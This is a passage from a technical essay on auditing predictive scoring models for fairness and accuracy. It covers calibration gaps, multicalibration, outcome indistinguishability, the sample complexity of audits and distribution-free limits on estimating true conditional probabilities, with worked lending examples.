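Overlapping confidence intervals are fairly weak evidence of calibration, since intervals also overlap when a sample is too small to reveal a difference. The researchers also couldn't measure excess risk directly, because nobody knows the best possible prediction for these people, so they used the number of training examples and features as substitutes. Still, the proof doesn't depend on the experiments. It lets auditors infer from a large calibration gap that a model is far from E[Y | X, S], but it doesn't support the reverse inference.

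### Calibrated scores that ignore the applicant

A small calibration gap does not show that a model is close to the benchmark. Liu and colleagues give the simplest counterexample, a model that gives everyone their group's base rate. In the running example, that is 1/2 for group 1 and 2/3 for group 2, and both scores are perfectly calibrated. The model's departure from f* is still 0.069, only slightly less than the 0.083 for a model that gives everyone 1/2 and so is miscalibrated for group 2.

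More generally, a developer can discard any of the information in the features and still get a calibrated score by predicting the average outcome for people in the same group who match on what is left. A lender can therefore discriminate by ignoring information about one group. Suppose it gives each member of group 1 their true chance of repaying as a score, gives everyone in group 2 that group's base rate of 2/3, and approves anyone who scores at least 0.7. The scores would pass a calibration audit in both groups, but the lender would approve 30% of group 1 and nobody in group 2, even though 51% of group 2 have a true chance of at least 0.7.

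*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) compares this strategy to redlining, in which lenders deliberately relied on coarse information, usually an applicant's neighbourhood, to refuse loans to well-qualified members of minorities. The paper describes how a court could do the reverse by ignoring information about the group it favours. Suppose an algorithm uses prior arrests to assign Black defendants risks of 10%, 20% or 40%, but gives every white defendant the white average. If that average is 20% and a judge detains everyone above 30%, only Black defendants will be detained. The paper found no evidence that organisations had deliberately ignored information in this way, but a developer with poor data on one group could produce the same pattern by accident.

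A developer can also fix a bad model's calibration without improving the model much. Recalibration replaces each score with the outcome rate among people who received it. If the lender recalibrates f separately in each group, everyone in group 1 gets 1/2, and scores in group 2 range from 1/2 to 3/4. The new scores pass the calibration test perfectly, but their departure from f* is 0.067, only slightly below the base-rate model's 0.069.

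All of these scores use the group as an input. A ban on doing so makes the test stricter, and in the running example it makes exact calibration conclusive. Take the people who score v on a group-blind model, and suppose it is calibrated in group 1, so that their true chances average v there. The same values of x occur in group 2, but weighted in proportion to x. The average in group 2 is therefore

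v + (variance of x in group 1 among people who score v)/v

This equals v only if the variance is zero, which means everyone who scores v has a true chance of v. So f* is the only group-blind predictor here that is calibrated in both groups.

I would not rely on this result in a real audit. It holds because people with higher true chances are steadily more common in group 2 than in group 1. If the lender ignored a feature that revealed exactly who would repay, a score of x would still be group-blind and calibrated in both groups, but far from the true conditional expectation. An audit also has to allow some calibration error. A lender that gives a score of 0.25 to everyone below x = 1/2 and 0.75 to everyone else is perfectly calibrated in group 1 and off by at most 0.083 in group 2, but its scores typically miss the true chance by 0.14.

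### The range that scores and outcomes allow

We can now work out exactly how much an auditor can learn about the departure from f* without seeing the features. Let C be the outcome rate among people with the same score. Then

E[(f − f*)²] = E[(f − C)²] + E[(C − f*)²]

The cross term is zero because f* averages C among people with the same score. The first term is the squared calibration error, here taken over the whole population, and an auditor can estimate it from scores and outcomes. The second is the grouping loss, which *Beyond calibration* (2022) describes as the variation of the true probabilities around their average. Adding the noise gives the full mean squared error:

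mean squared error = squared calibration error + grouping loss + noise

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, derive this identity and extend it to other losses. In their example, half the population has a 90% chance of the outcome and the other half has a 10% chance. A model that predicts 50% for everyone has no calibration error but a grouping loss of 0.16. They point out that recalibration can reduce only the calibration error. To reduce the grouping loss, a developer has to build a score that retains more of the information in the features.

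None of the terms can be negative, so

squared calibration error ≤ departure from f* ≤ mean squared error

If group membership doesn't help predict the outcome once the features are known, the auditor can replace C with the outcome rate for each score and group. This raises the lower end for the constructed f from 0.029 to 0.038. Otherwise, the group-specific version can be wrong. For example, when everyone has the same features and the groups repay at rates of 60% and 40%, a model that scores everyone 0.5 has a calibration error of 0.01 by group but matches f* exactly.

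For the running example, where the group does add nothing, the figures are:

| Score | Squared calibration error by group | Departure from f* | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| f* | 0 | 0 | 0.167 |
| g | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.175 |
| Group's base rate | 0 | 0.069 | 0.236 |
| f, recalibrated by group | 0 | 0.067 | 0.233 |
| f | 0.038 | 0.104 | 0.271 |

An auditor without the features can calculate the outer two columns but not the middle one. Collecting more people's scores and outcomes would not narrow the range, because both ends are possible. Two hypothetical lenders illustrate this for f. They have different files but the same joint distribution of outcome, group and score.

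The first lender's files contain no relevant information beyond the score and the group, so the best possible prediction is the outcome rate for each combination of score and group, and the departure is 0.038. The second lender's files also contain a feature that reveals exactly who will repay, which the model does not use. The best possible prediction is therefore 0 or 1 for every applicant, and the departure is the whole mean squared error, 0.271. Both lenders would give the auditor the same table of outcomes, groups and scores.

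The upper end offers some assurance when the mean squared error is very low. If the error is 0.01, the typical miss is at most 0.1, whatever the files contain. For a calibrated score, the mean squared error is the average of v(1 − v), so it is low only if most scores are close to 0 or 1. A calibrated model that gives half its applicants 0.02 and the other half 0.98 has a mean squared error of about 0.02. If a calibrated model's scores are all between 0.3 and 0.7, the error is at least 0.21, and the typical miss could be 0.46 or more.

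Rare outcomes need particular care. If 5% of borrowers default and a model gives everyone a default risk of 5%, its mean squared error is only 0.0475, but the typical miss could be as high as 0.22, more than four times the mean squared error.

Testing calibration at more scores would not close the range either. Matsui Smola and Smola point out that calibration is infinitely many criteria, but they all depend only on the score and the outcome, so groups can pass every one and still differ in features that the score doesn't capture. An auditor has to divide applicants by something other than the score to find out whether a score of 0.7 combines some whose chance of the outcome is 0.5 with others whose chance is 0.9.

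## Testing calibration across many subgroups

A lender can approve men and women at equal rates, and Black and white applicants at equal rates, while rejecting every Black woman. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a population in which race and sex are independent and evenly split, and a classifier that accepts Black men, white women and nobody else:

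| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who compares the sexes and then the races finds a 50% approval rate in every group. Checking outcomes may not reveal the problem either, because if half the people in each combination of sex and race would repay, the true positive rate is also 50% for each sex and each race. Kearns and colleagues found that ordinary training methods can produce similar violations on real data, even when no one intends them.

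### Searching for an unfair subgroup

An auditor can also check the four cells, but the number of cells grows quickly as attributes are added. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, an auditor who defines each subgroup by which attributes its members must have would need to check over a million subgroups.

The auditor also can't require fairness for every conceivable subgroup. Any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it happened to get wrong, and nobody could have picked out that set in advance. Kearns and colleagues therefore fix a collection of subgroups that simple rules can define, such as "female and over 40", and require for each one

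(subgroup's share of the population) × (gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate) ≤ γ

The test weights each disparity by the subgroup's share of the population because estimates of rates in tiny subgroups are unreliable. This weighting also makes the test lenient towards small minorities. With a tolerance of γ = 0.01, a subgroup that makes up 2% of the population can have an acceptance rate 50 percentage points below the average and still pass.

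Finding the worst subgroup turns out to be a prediction problem. Suppose the lender approves half of all applicants, and an auditor tries to guess its decisions from protected attributes alone, by guessing "approved" for members of some subgroup and "rejected" for everyone else. If the subgroup's approval rate is above average, the share of correct guesses is

1/2 + 2 × (subgroup's share) × (gap in approval rates)

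With Black men as the subgroup, this is 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 × 1/2, or 75%. For a subgroup with a low approval rate, the auditor reverses the guesses. So membership in a subgroup that violates the requirement predicts the lender's decisions better than a coin flip, and any rule in the collection that does the same identifies a subgroup with a gap.

Computer scientists call this prediction problem weak agnostic learning. "Agnostic" means the learner does not assume any rule in the collection predicts perfectly. "Weak" means the learner only has to beat a coin flip by some margin whenever the best rule in the collection beats a coin flip by a larger margin. Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing a collection for equal selection rates is equivalent to weakly agnostically learning it. The same holds for false positive rates when the data include only people with Y = 0.

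Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve this problem in a reasonable time on every dataset, even for subgroups defined by a few attributes joined with "and", or by a cut-off on a weighted sum of attributes. In practice, people routinely train useful classifiers on problems that are just as hard in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues studied models that predicted which of 1,994 US communities had high violent crime, and used plain linear regression to search for unfair subgroups based on 18 race-related attributes. Using this search, they trained models with similar false positive rates across the subgroups and much less error than the 30% from always predicting low crime. They measured these results on the training data, so the results are weak evidence about new communities.

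A heuristic search can show that a model is miscalibrated on some subgroup, but it can't rule out that such a subgroup exists. Anyone can check a reported subgroup by computing two rates, whereas a search that finds nothing may have missed one. Testing many subgroups can also produce false alarms by chance. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2024) shows how to limit the expected share of false alarms among flagged subgroups, for example when testing 58 subgroups in the COMPAS data.

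More checks of this kind would not bring a model closer to f*. If a lender's average score had to be the same in every subgroup defined by x, only a constant score would pass. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) choose queries adaptively to estimate the largest gap in average predictions between any two of several groups. In their experiments, the estimates could be accurate even when several models were consistent with the answers. They count this as an advantage because it protects the owner's model from copying, but it is a drawback for the tracking claim because the audit does not determine which of those models the owner has.

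### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Calibration behaves differently as the list of subgroups grows, because f* passes every time. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, define two criteria on this basis. The weaker one, which later papers call multiaccuracy, requires the average score to be about right in every subgroup A of a chosen collection:

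|E[f(X) − f*(X) | A]| ≤ α

Multicalibration requires this at every score as well:

|v − E[f*(X) | A, f(X) = v]| ≤ α, for every subgroup A and every score v

In both cases the subgroups can overlap. Multicalibration exempts a small fraction of each subgroup from the calibration requirement, because some scores may belong to very few people.

Although f* appears in both formulas, an auditor can test them with outcomes. If the features determine who belongs to A, the average of f* in A equals the average of Y in A. (If A also depends on the protected group, this again requires that the group add nothing to the prediction once X is known.)

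Hébert-Johnson and colleagues explain how to choose the collection of subgroups by imagining an auditor who waits for the outcomes and then picks out a subgroup that did better than the model predicted. The developer may have been lazy and overlooked these people's potential, or the people may have been lucky. The developer is at fault only if someone could have identified the subgroup from the data beforehand. So the collection should contain the subgroups that some limited kind of computation can identify, such as all those defined by combinations of four attributes or by small decision trees.

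Multicalibration does not require equal error rates. One example is a company that predicts genetic disorders, including Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. Nobody would want the company to lower its Ashkenazi customers' predicted risks to match everyone else's. But it shouldn't base its predictions on ancestry alone, and multicalibration makes the company look for differences in risk within each population.

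### Finding and correcting biased averages

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also give an algorithm that makes any predictor multicalibrated. In outline:

1. Start with any scores, such as 1/2 for everyone.
2. Look for a subgroup and a score level where the average score differs from the average outcome by more than α.
3. Add the difference to the score of everyone in that cell. Replace any score below 0 with 0 and any score above 1 with 1.
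4. Repeat until no such cell is left.

A correction in one cell can create a bias in another that overlaps with it, so it isn't obvious that the algorithm ever stops. The proof that it does uses the departure from f*. Suppose the cell contains a share m of the population, and let δ be the average of f* − f in the cell. Adding δ to the scores changes the departure only inside the cell, where it falls by

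m × E[(f* − f)² − (f* − f − δ)² | cell] = m × (2δ × δ − δ²) = mδ²

Replacing scores outside the range from 0 to 1 can only bring them closer to f*. If the algorithm considers only cells with a share of at least γ and a bias of at least α, each correction therefore reduces the departure by at least γα². The departure is at most 1 to begin with and can't fall below 0, so the algorithm makes at most

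1/(γα²)

corrections. With γ = 0.01 and α = 0.05, that is 40,000. Starting from 1/2 cuts the limit to 10,000, because the departure is then at most 1/4.

This argument assumes that the developer knows the average outcome in each cell exactly. For multiaccuracy, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that estimates with an error of up to α/4 still guarantee 3/16 of the reduction, so the limit rises about fivefold. In multicalibration, the cells depend on the current scores, which depend on earlier estimates from the same data, so the algorithm can end up correcting quirks of the sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues address this with methods from differential privacy, which add random noise to the estimates so that no single person's record affects them much.

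Multicalibration reduces accuracy little or not at all, because every correction moves the scores towards f*. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a developer can make any model multicalibrated while increasing its error relative to f* by at most 6α, and that large corrections to the scores make them more accurate. A developer who enforces demographic parity or equalized odds has no such guarantee.

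### One subgroup in the running example

Chzhen and Schreuder's predictor f is right about group 1 on average. Taking only the members of group 1 with x below 1/2 changes the picture. The average of √(x(1 − x)) over this range is π/8, so their average score is

(1 + 2 × 1/4 + 2 × π/8)/4 = 0.57

while only 25% of them repay. Those with x above 1/2 have an average score of 0.43, and 75% of them repay. The two biases cancel in the group as a whole, which is why the group average shows nothing wrong.

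We now apply the correction to everyone, regardless of group. It lowers scores by about 0.32 where x is below 1/2 and raises them by about 0.32 where x is above 1/2. The departure from f* falls from 0.104 to 0.0009, and the typical error from 0.32 to 0.03. The original model was worse than a constant, but after two corrections it is closer to f* than g is, the most accurate predictor with parity. The corrected model doesn't use S. It no longer satisfies demographic parity, as we would expect of any model this close to f*.

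The repair works so well because f is wrong by a similar amount, between 0.25 and 0.36, throughout each half. It also depends on splitting the group at the right place. Suppose the auditor had instead divided group 1 into a middle half, with x between 1/4 and 3/4, and an outer half. People in each half repay 50% of the time. A model that gives everyone in group 1 a score of 1/2 would be perfectly calibrated in the whole group and in both halves, but its departure from f* would be 1/12.

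### What a pass implies about f*

Let r(x) = f*(x) − f(x) be the residual, the amount by which the model underestimates a person's true chance. It helps to replace subgroups with test functions c(x) that take values between −1 and 1. A subgroup is the special case where c is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. Multiaccuracy for test functions requires

|E[c(X) r(X)]| ≤ α, for every c in the collection

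If the collection contains r, we can set c = r. The left side then becomes E[r(X)²], which is the departure from f*, so the departure is at most α. A pass at α = 0.01 therefore means a root-mean-square error of at most 0.1.

Subgroups alone can give nearly as good a bound. If the collection contains the set of everyone the model scores too low and the set of everyone it scores too high, the bias summed over each set is at most α. The average absolute error is then at most 2α. Because no error is larger than 1, the departure is also at most 2α.

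The collection doesn't have to contain r exactly. Suppose it contains a function c whose root mean square distance from r is at most half the root mean square of r. Splitting r into c and r − c gives

E[r²] = E[rc] + E[r(r − c)] ≤ α + ½E[r²]

so the departure is at most 2α. The better the collection can approximate the residual, the stronger the guarantee.

This is the first test so far that can support the tracking claim even when outcomes are hard to predict. But the bound holds only if the collection contains something that resembles the residual, and an auditor who knew the residual would already know f*. The collection made up of the middle and outer halves of group 1 fails this condition. So does any collection defined by x alone if, as in the earlier example, the lender ignores a feature that reveals who will repay. A score of x then passes on every subgroup, despite a departure of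 1/6.

Partial knowledge of how the true chance varies may help an auditor. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) constructs a case in which the true chance rises in steps along a single ordered feature. With a small number of carefully designed groups, a model's prediction error in this case is at most its multicalibration error multiplied by a factor that grows only logarithmically with the number of feature values. But this bound depends on knowing that the true chance rises with the feature. In general, the paper notes, a multicalibrated model can be much coarser than E[Y | X].

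### Certifying a model against a class of tests

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, draw a different conclusion from this difficulty. They doubt that anyone can say what an individual's true probability is when every person has a unique set of features. Unmeasured facts might even fully determine the outcomes. So they ask whether anyone could tell real outcomes from outcomes simulated from the model's predictions.

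Outcome indistinguishability compares two tables that list the same people. The first contains their real outcomes. In the second, a computer has drawn each person's outcome at random, using the model's score as the probability. A test takes a row and returns yes or no. The model satisfies outcome indistinguishability for a class of tests if, for every test in the class, the share of rows that get a yes differs by at most ε between the two tables.

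In the running example, one test checks whether x is below 1/2 and the person repaid. It returns yes for 12.5% of real members of group 1, but for 28.6% if the outcomes come from f. This test alone refutes f unless ε is above 0.16.

Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels by what the auditor's tests can use:

- **No access:** people's features and outcomes. This is roughly equivalent to multiaccuracy.
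- **Sample access:** the model's scores for those people as well. This is roughly equivalent to multicalibration.
- **Oracle access:** the model's score for any case that the auditor cares to submit.
- **Code access:** the program itself.

The upper two levels are harder to satisfy. A developer can always pass the lower two with a model only moderately more complex than the tests. For the upper two, the size of the paper's construction grows exponentially in 1/ε², and the paper proves under plausible assumptions that some blow-up is unavoidable. It presents this as a scientific argument for letting auditors query a risk tool directly, instead of only giving them its past predictions.

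One of their examples shows the limit of any such certificate. Suppose half the population is certain to repay and half to default, but no feasible computation can tell the two halves apart. A model that scores everyone 1/2 then passes every feasible test, even though every score is wrong by 1/2 and the model's departure from f* is 1/4. I think a certificate could still be useful to a lender here, because no usable model would do better. But it would have to specify the class of tests and the tolerance, and it couldn't accurately describe the scores as people's true chances.

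### The work of checking a finished model

A regulator normally has to measure how far a model trained by someone else falls short of multicalibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) shows that this measurement can be harder than training a multicalibrated model from scratch.

The usual error measure adds up the sizes of the biases at each score level within a subgroup, weighting each level by the number of people in it. The model's error is the total for the worst subgroup. To find that subgroup, the auditor has to allow for scores that are too high at some levels and too low at others, which gives 2^m combinations of directions for m score levels. Okoroafor's method for a precise estimate runs a training routine once per combination, so 10 levels need 1,024 runs and 100 levels need more than 10³⁰. Okoroafor proves that no efficient algorithm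 can closely approximate the error in general unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomized solution. This is true even for some collections of subgroups in which finding the best single subgroup is easy, so the obstacle is separate from the one Kearns and colleagues identified.

An auditor can get around this in two ways. The first is to accept an estimate that could be off by a factor of √m, which takes fewer than 4m runs. The second is to measure a stricter quantity, the swap multicalibration error, which allows a different worst subgroup at each score level and takes only 2m runs. The swap error is never smaller than the ordinary one, so a model with a low swap error also has a low ordinary error. However, measuring the swap error requires more data. Let d be the VC dimension of the collection, a measure of how many different ways its subgroups can divide people up. Ignoring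 constants and logarithms, the auditor needs about md/ε² records for the swap error and (d + m)/ε² for the ordinary one. With m = 10 score levels and d = 20, the swap error needs nearly seven times as many records.

Developers also need enough data to multicalibrate a model. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* shows that about 1/ε³ records are necessary and sufficient when the collection of subgroups grows as the tolerance ε shrinks. Ordinary calibration requires only 1/ε², because a developer can achieve it by estimating one average and predicting it for everyone. The table ignores constants and logarithms, so only the comparison between rows is meaningful.

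| Guarantee | Records needed | With ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration in the whole population | 1/ε² | 400 |
| Multicalibration, best possible | 1/ε³ | 8,000 |
| Multicalibration, original algorithm | 1/ε⁷ | 1.28 billion |

The first algorithms to achieve the best rate go through the subgroups one by one, which is impossible for a very large collection. Okoroafor's algorithm instead uses an ordinary training routine and needs about d/ε³ records, whereas earlier algorithms of this kind needed 1/ε⁷ or more. More records are needed for targets that a developer has to estimate in stages, such as a variance, which requires estimating the mean first. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) finds rates of 1/ε⁴ for two stages and 1/ε⁵ for three.

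If the number of subgroups is small and fixed, the rate drops back to 1/ε². With k subgroups, people fall into at most 2^k cells based on their subgroup memberships, and the developer can estimate the average outcome in each cell. All these results weight each subgroup's error by its share of the population, so a tolerance of 0.01 gives no guarantee for a subgroup that makes up 1% of the population.

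### Results on real models

*When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad study of whether developers need a special algorithm to calibrate models across subgroups. The researchers ran 40,000 experiments with 8 datasets and 10 kinds of model, from simple decision trees to language models with 90 million parameters. A correction step needs data that was not used for training, so they compared corrected models with models trained on all the data.

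According to *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026), Hansen and colleagues found that for some tasks, models designed only for ordinary calibration achieved better multicalibration than setting data aside for a separate correction step. The paper attributes part of the difficulty to rounding. The algorithms repeatedly round scores to a limited set of values, because otherwise almost no two people would have the same score.

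Later work is more favourable to correction. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) avoids the rounding by fitting small decision trees to the model's errors. It also found cases where the uncorrected model had little room for improvement, but concluded that correction generally reduces the error further.

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method built for use at Meta, where most of the team works. Developers choose the relevant features, such as age and country, but don't have to define any subgroups. MCGrad trains decision trees to correct the model's scores, using those features and the scores as inputs. It repeats this on the corrected scores until the loss on held-out data stops falling.

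The experiments used 11 public datasets and started from a logistic regression on each. The table gives the average reduction in multicalibration error, measured here as the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any subgroup. Isotonic regression is a standard method that adjusts scores for the population as a whole.

| Method | Fewer than 15 named subgroups | Many subgroups, not named in advance |
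|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 54% | 56% |
| Small trees, no rounding | 51% | 12% |
| Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm | 36% | 1% |
| Isotonic regression | 16% | 10% |

The two methods in the middle rows received the named subgroups as input. They reduced the errors in those subgroups but left most of the errors elsewhere, as we would expect if a guarantee covers only its own collection of subgroups. A certificate based on the named subgroups would have made both methods look much better than they were. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm also increased the error across the wider set on 4 of the 11 datasets, although in theory corrections bring scores closer to f*. The likely reasons are overfitting and rounding. MCGrad's gains were large partly because it started from a logistic regression, which misses many patterns that trees can pick up.

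Speed matters when a model serves live traffic. With 1,000 subgroups, MCGrad took about 20 microseconds per prediction, compared with about 1,300 for the small trees and 5,000 for the original algorithm.

Meta has used MCGrad on hundreds of models. In live comparisons on 27 of them, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling, a simple calibration method, on 24. Tax and colleagues evaluated another 120 models with and without MCGrad. Log loss, a standard measure of error for probabilities, improved on 88.7% of them, and ordinary calibration error improved on 86%. The median gain in log loss was only 1.4%, and a few models got worse, mostly because engineers had set up the training and test data incorrectly. These figures cover each model's whole population, so they don't measure how much the errors in subgroups fell.

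## Measuring the distance from the conditional expectation directly

An auditor could skip the fairness statistics and try to estimate E[(f(X) − f*(X))²] directly. Nobody knows f*, but a more accurate model or a second outcome for the same features would help. Without either, the auditor has to assume something about f*.

### Comparing the model with a rival

Suppose the auditor trains a rival model h on the same features and finds that its mean squared error is lower than f's by D. Both errors contain the same noise, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other:

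D = E[(f − f*)²] − E[(h − f*)²] ≤ E[(f − f*)²]

So f departs from f* by at least D, and the auditor doesn't need to know how good h is.

Even a crude rival predictor can give a useful lower bound on the departure. In the running example, suppose h gives 0.25 to everyone with x below 1/2 and 0.75 to everyone else. Its squared error is 0.188, against 0.271 for Chzhen and Schreuder's predictor f. The departure of f is therefore at least 0.083 (the true value is 0.104), and its typical error is at least 0.29.

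The rival may use only the features that f could have used. Otherwise, D also includes the value of the extra information. The auditor has to compare the models on fresh records, because an overfit model looks more accurate than it is on its own training data. For each person, the difference between the two squared errors lies between −1 and 1, so with 10,000 fresh records the standard error of D is at most 0.01.

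A failed search for a better rival proves much less. Rearranging the equation shows that f's departure is D plus h's departure, so to certify f, the auditor would need an upper limit on h's departure, which is the original problem with a different model. As in Dwork and colleagues' example, if no feasible computation can separate the people who will repay from those who won't, no feasible rival will beat a model that gives everyone 1/2.

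### Two outcomes for the same features

Now suppose the auditor has two outcomes, Y and Y′, for each set of features. They are independent given the features, and both have mean f*(x). Among people with features x, the score f(x) is a fixed number, so the average of the product is the product of the averages:

E[(f(x) − Y)(f(x) − Y′) | X = x] = (f(x) − f*(x))²

Averaging over everyone gives

E[(f(X) − Y)(f(X) − Y′)] = E[(f(X) − f*(X))²]

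The left side contains nothing unknown, and the right side is the departure. For example, suppose a model gives 0.7 to people whose true chance is 0.5:

| Outcomes | Share of pairs | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | 25% | (−0.3) × (−0.3) = 0.09 |
| One 1, one 0 | 50% | (−0.3) × 0.7 = −0.21 |
| Both 0 | 25% | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |

The average product is 0.04, which is the square of the 0.2 gap. With only one outcome per person, the auditor would get a squared error of 0.29, most of it noise.

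The auditor needs to know that both outcomes belong to the same features, but doesn't need to see those features. With one outcome per person, the departure of the running example's f could be anywhere from 0.038 to 0.271, depending on what other features the lender's files contained. A second outcome would let the auditor estimate the actual value. If the files contained a feature that fixed the outcome, Y and Y′ would always match and the average product would be 0.271. With ten thousand pairs, the standard error is at most about 0.006.

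*Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) uses a version that works for any number of repeats. It squares the difference between the average outcome at a feature value and the model's prediction, then subtracts the sample variance divided by the number of outcomes. With two outcomes, this equals the product above.

Two outcomes from the same person usually can't be used to measure this distance, because both depend on factors missing from the file. Suppose half the applicants with a certain file always repay and half never do. A score of 0.5 matches f* exactly, but two loans to the same borrower always end the same way, so the average product of the two errors (outcome minus score) is 0.25 instead of 0. The second outcome has to come from a different person, chosen at random from those with an identical file.

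Suitable data exist where several people have labelled the same item. About 50 people labelled each of the 10,000 images in CIFAR-10H, and the language dataset ChaosNLI has 100 labels per item. An auditor could use such labels to check a model that predicts how people would classify an image or a comment. Repeated laboratory measurements of one sample might also work if their errors are independent. But lenders and employers see only one result per loan or hire, and two people's detailed files rarely match.

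*Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) builds the same idea into training. The model learns to predict two independent answers to one question. If its prediction of the second answer depends on the first, the model has not learned the true probability. When the paired predictions are calibrated, the predicted covariance between the two answers equals the average squared gap between the model's single-answer prediction and the true probability, across questions the model treats alike.

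### The lowest achievable error

Repeated labels also show how much error no model can avoid. For squared error, the noise is half the average of (Y − Y′)². For yes-or-no decisions, the lowest achievable error rate is called the Bayes error:

E[min(f*(X), 1 − f*(X))]

In the running example it is 25%.

In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) estimate the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve, from soft labels. Each soft label is the probability c that an item is positive, and the estimate is the average of the smaller of c and 1 − c across items. This needs no model or features, which helps when medical records are confidential. If the soft labels are exact, 10,000 of them give an estimate within 0.007 of the true value with 95% probability.

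In practice, researchers use the share of annotators who said yes, which makes the estimate too low on average. With two labels per person in the running example, the estimate would average 16.7% instead of 25%. For 10,000 images with 50 labels each, Ishida and colleagues' theory allowed a bias as large as 0.557, which is useless as a guarantee. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) lowers that limit to 0.00276 for a two-class version of CIFAR-10, where the best model is wrong on 0.05% of images. The bias shrinks quickly with more labels when most items are clear-cut, but slowly when many are close to 50–50, as loan applications might be.

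Ishida and colleagues found that an image model's error was below their estimate of the lowest possible error for CIFAR-10H. The likely reason is that the CIFAR-10H annotators saw only shrunken images, while the original labels came from a process that began with full-size ones. When the researchers scored the model against labels drawn from the CIFAR-10H annotators, its error was about equal to the estimated minimum or slightly above it. An auditor who asked loan officers for probabilities could make the same mistake, because the officers' uncertainty may differ from the uncertainty in repayment.

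Calibrating the soft labels does not always fix this. Ushio and colleagues give the example of two equally common classes that the features separate perfectly. A soft label of 0.5 for everyone is calibrated, but it gives an estimated minimum error of 50% when the true value is zero. They prove that if the soft labels rank everyone correctly by f*, then isotonic regression, which adjusts the labels without changing their order, gives an estimate that converges to the true value. I suspect a lender would find checking this ranking nearly as hard as checking the model.

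Even a reliable minimum would certify only the decisions, as with the lender that gives everyone either 0.49 or 0.51.

### What assumptions about f* buy

If files never match exactly, the auditor could pair similar applicants instead. Suppose f* changes by at most L per unit of distance between feature vectors. Two applicants a distance r apart have true chances within Lr of each other, so using the second applicant's outcome as Y′ changes the average product by at most Lr. In the running example L is 1, so the auditor can use pairs within 0.01 of each other to estimate the departure to within 0.01, apart from sampling error.

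This works badly with many features. With 20 features, a million records are only enough to cover the combinations of about two values per feature, so even the nearest applicants can be quite different.

The auditor could also estimate f* and use the estimate as the rival h. An assumption about f* then provides the missing limit on how far h is from f*. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, lists how fast the average error of standard estimates falls as the number of records n grows, given d features. The last column is our calculation for ten features.

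| Assumption about f* | Error shrinks like | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| It follows a known formula, such as a logistic one | √(d/n) | 4 times as much |
| It is smooth | n^(−2/(4+d)) | 128 times as much |
| Its rate of change is limited | n^(−1/(2+d)) | 4,096 times as much |

Assuming a formula for f* helps the auditor most, but it is also the easiest assumption to get wrong. If the auditor assumes f* is logistic and it isn't, the audit measures the model's distance from the best logistic approximation to f*, and a good model could fail because it captured something the formula left out.

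### What data can show without assumptions

Barber asks how much an auditor could learn about f* without assuming anything about its shape. The auditor has n independent records with yes-or-no outcomes and uses them to compute an interval for a new person's f*(X). The interval is distribution-free if it contains f*(X) with probability at least 1 − α under every distribution of features and outcomes. This probability is an average over both the records and the new person, so the interval may still often miss f*(X) for some kinds of people.

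Barber's first theorem is that, if no single feature vector has positive probability, a distribution-free interval must also contain the new person's outcome Y with probability at least 1 − α. Since Y is 0 or 1, the interval often has to include 0 or 1, even if everyone's true chance is 0.5.

To see why, suppose the auditor draws n records at random from a list of M people, who were themselves drawn from the population and whose outcomes are already fixed. The chance that anyone is drawn twice is at most n²/M, which is 1% for 10,000 records and a list of 10 billion. Without repeats, the records look like draws from the original population, where f* may lie between 0 and 1. But on the list, each person's true chance is 0 or 1. The auditor can't tell the two situations apart, so the interval has to be valid in both.

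The second theorem gives a minimum average length, again when no feature vector has positive probability. It depends on α and on how the true chances are distributed, but not on n. If every true chance lies between t and 1 − t, and α is below t, the average length is at least

1 − α/(2t)

For a 90% interval and true chances between 0.3 and 0.7, this is 0.83. Applying the full theorem to the running example gives 0.635, and the interval would be no shorter than that even with a billion records.

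We can use the same list to bound what an auditor could certify about the departure. On a very long list, f* equals the outcome, so the departure of any model is its whole squared error. An upper limit on the departure that holds with 90% confidence under every distribution must therefore be at least the squared error 90% of the time. In the running example, the auditor could not reliably certify a departure below 0.167, even for f* itself. The same is true of an auditor who sees only scores and outcomes. Access to the features lets the auditor build rival models and so refute more models, but without assumptions it doesn't help to certify one.

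*Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020) extends the result to calibration, where the interval is for E[Y | f(X)], the outcome rate among people with the same score. An interval that is valid under every distribution must also contain the outcome Y itself with probability at least 1 − α whenever no single score has positive probability. If the model's scores can take every value in some range and α is below 0.5, the interval's average width is at least 0.5 − α under some distribution, however large the sample.

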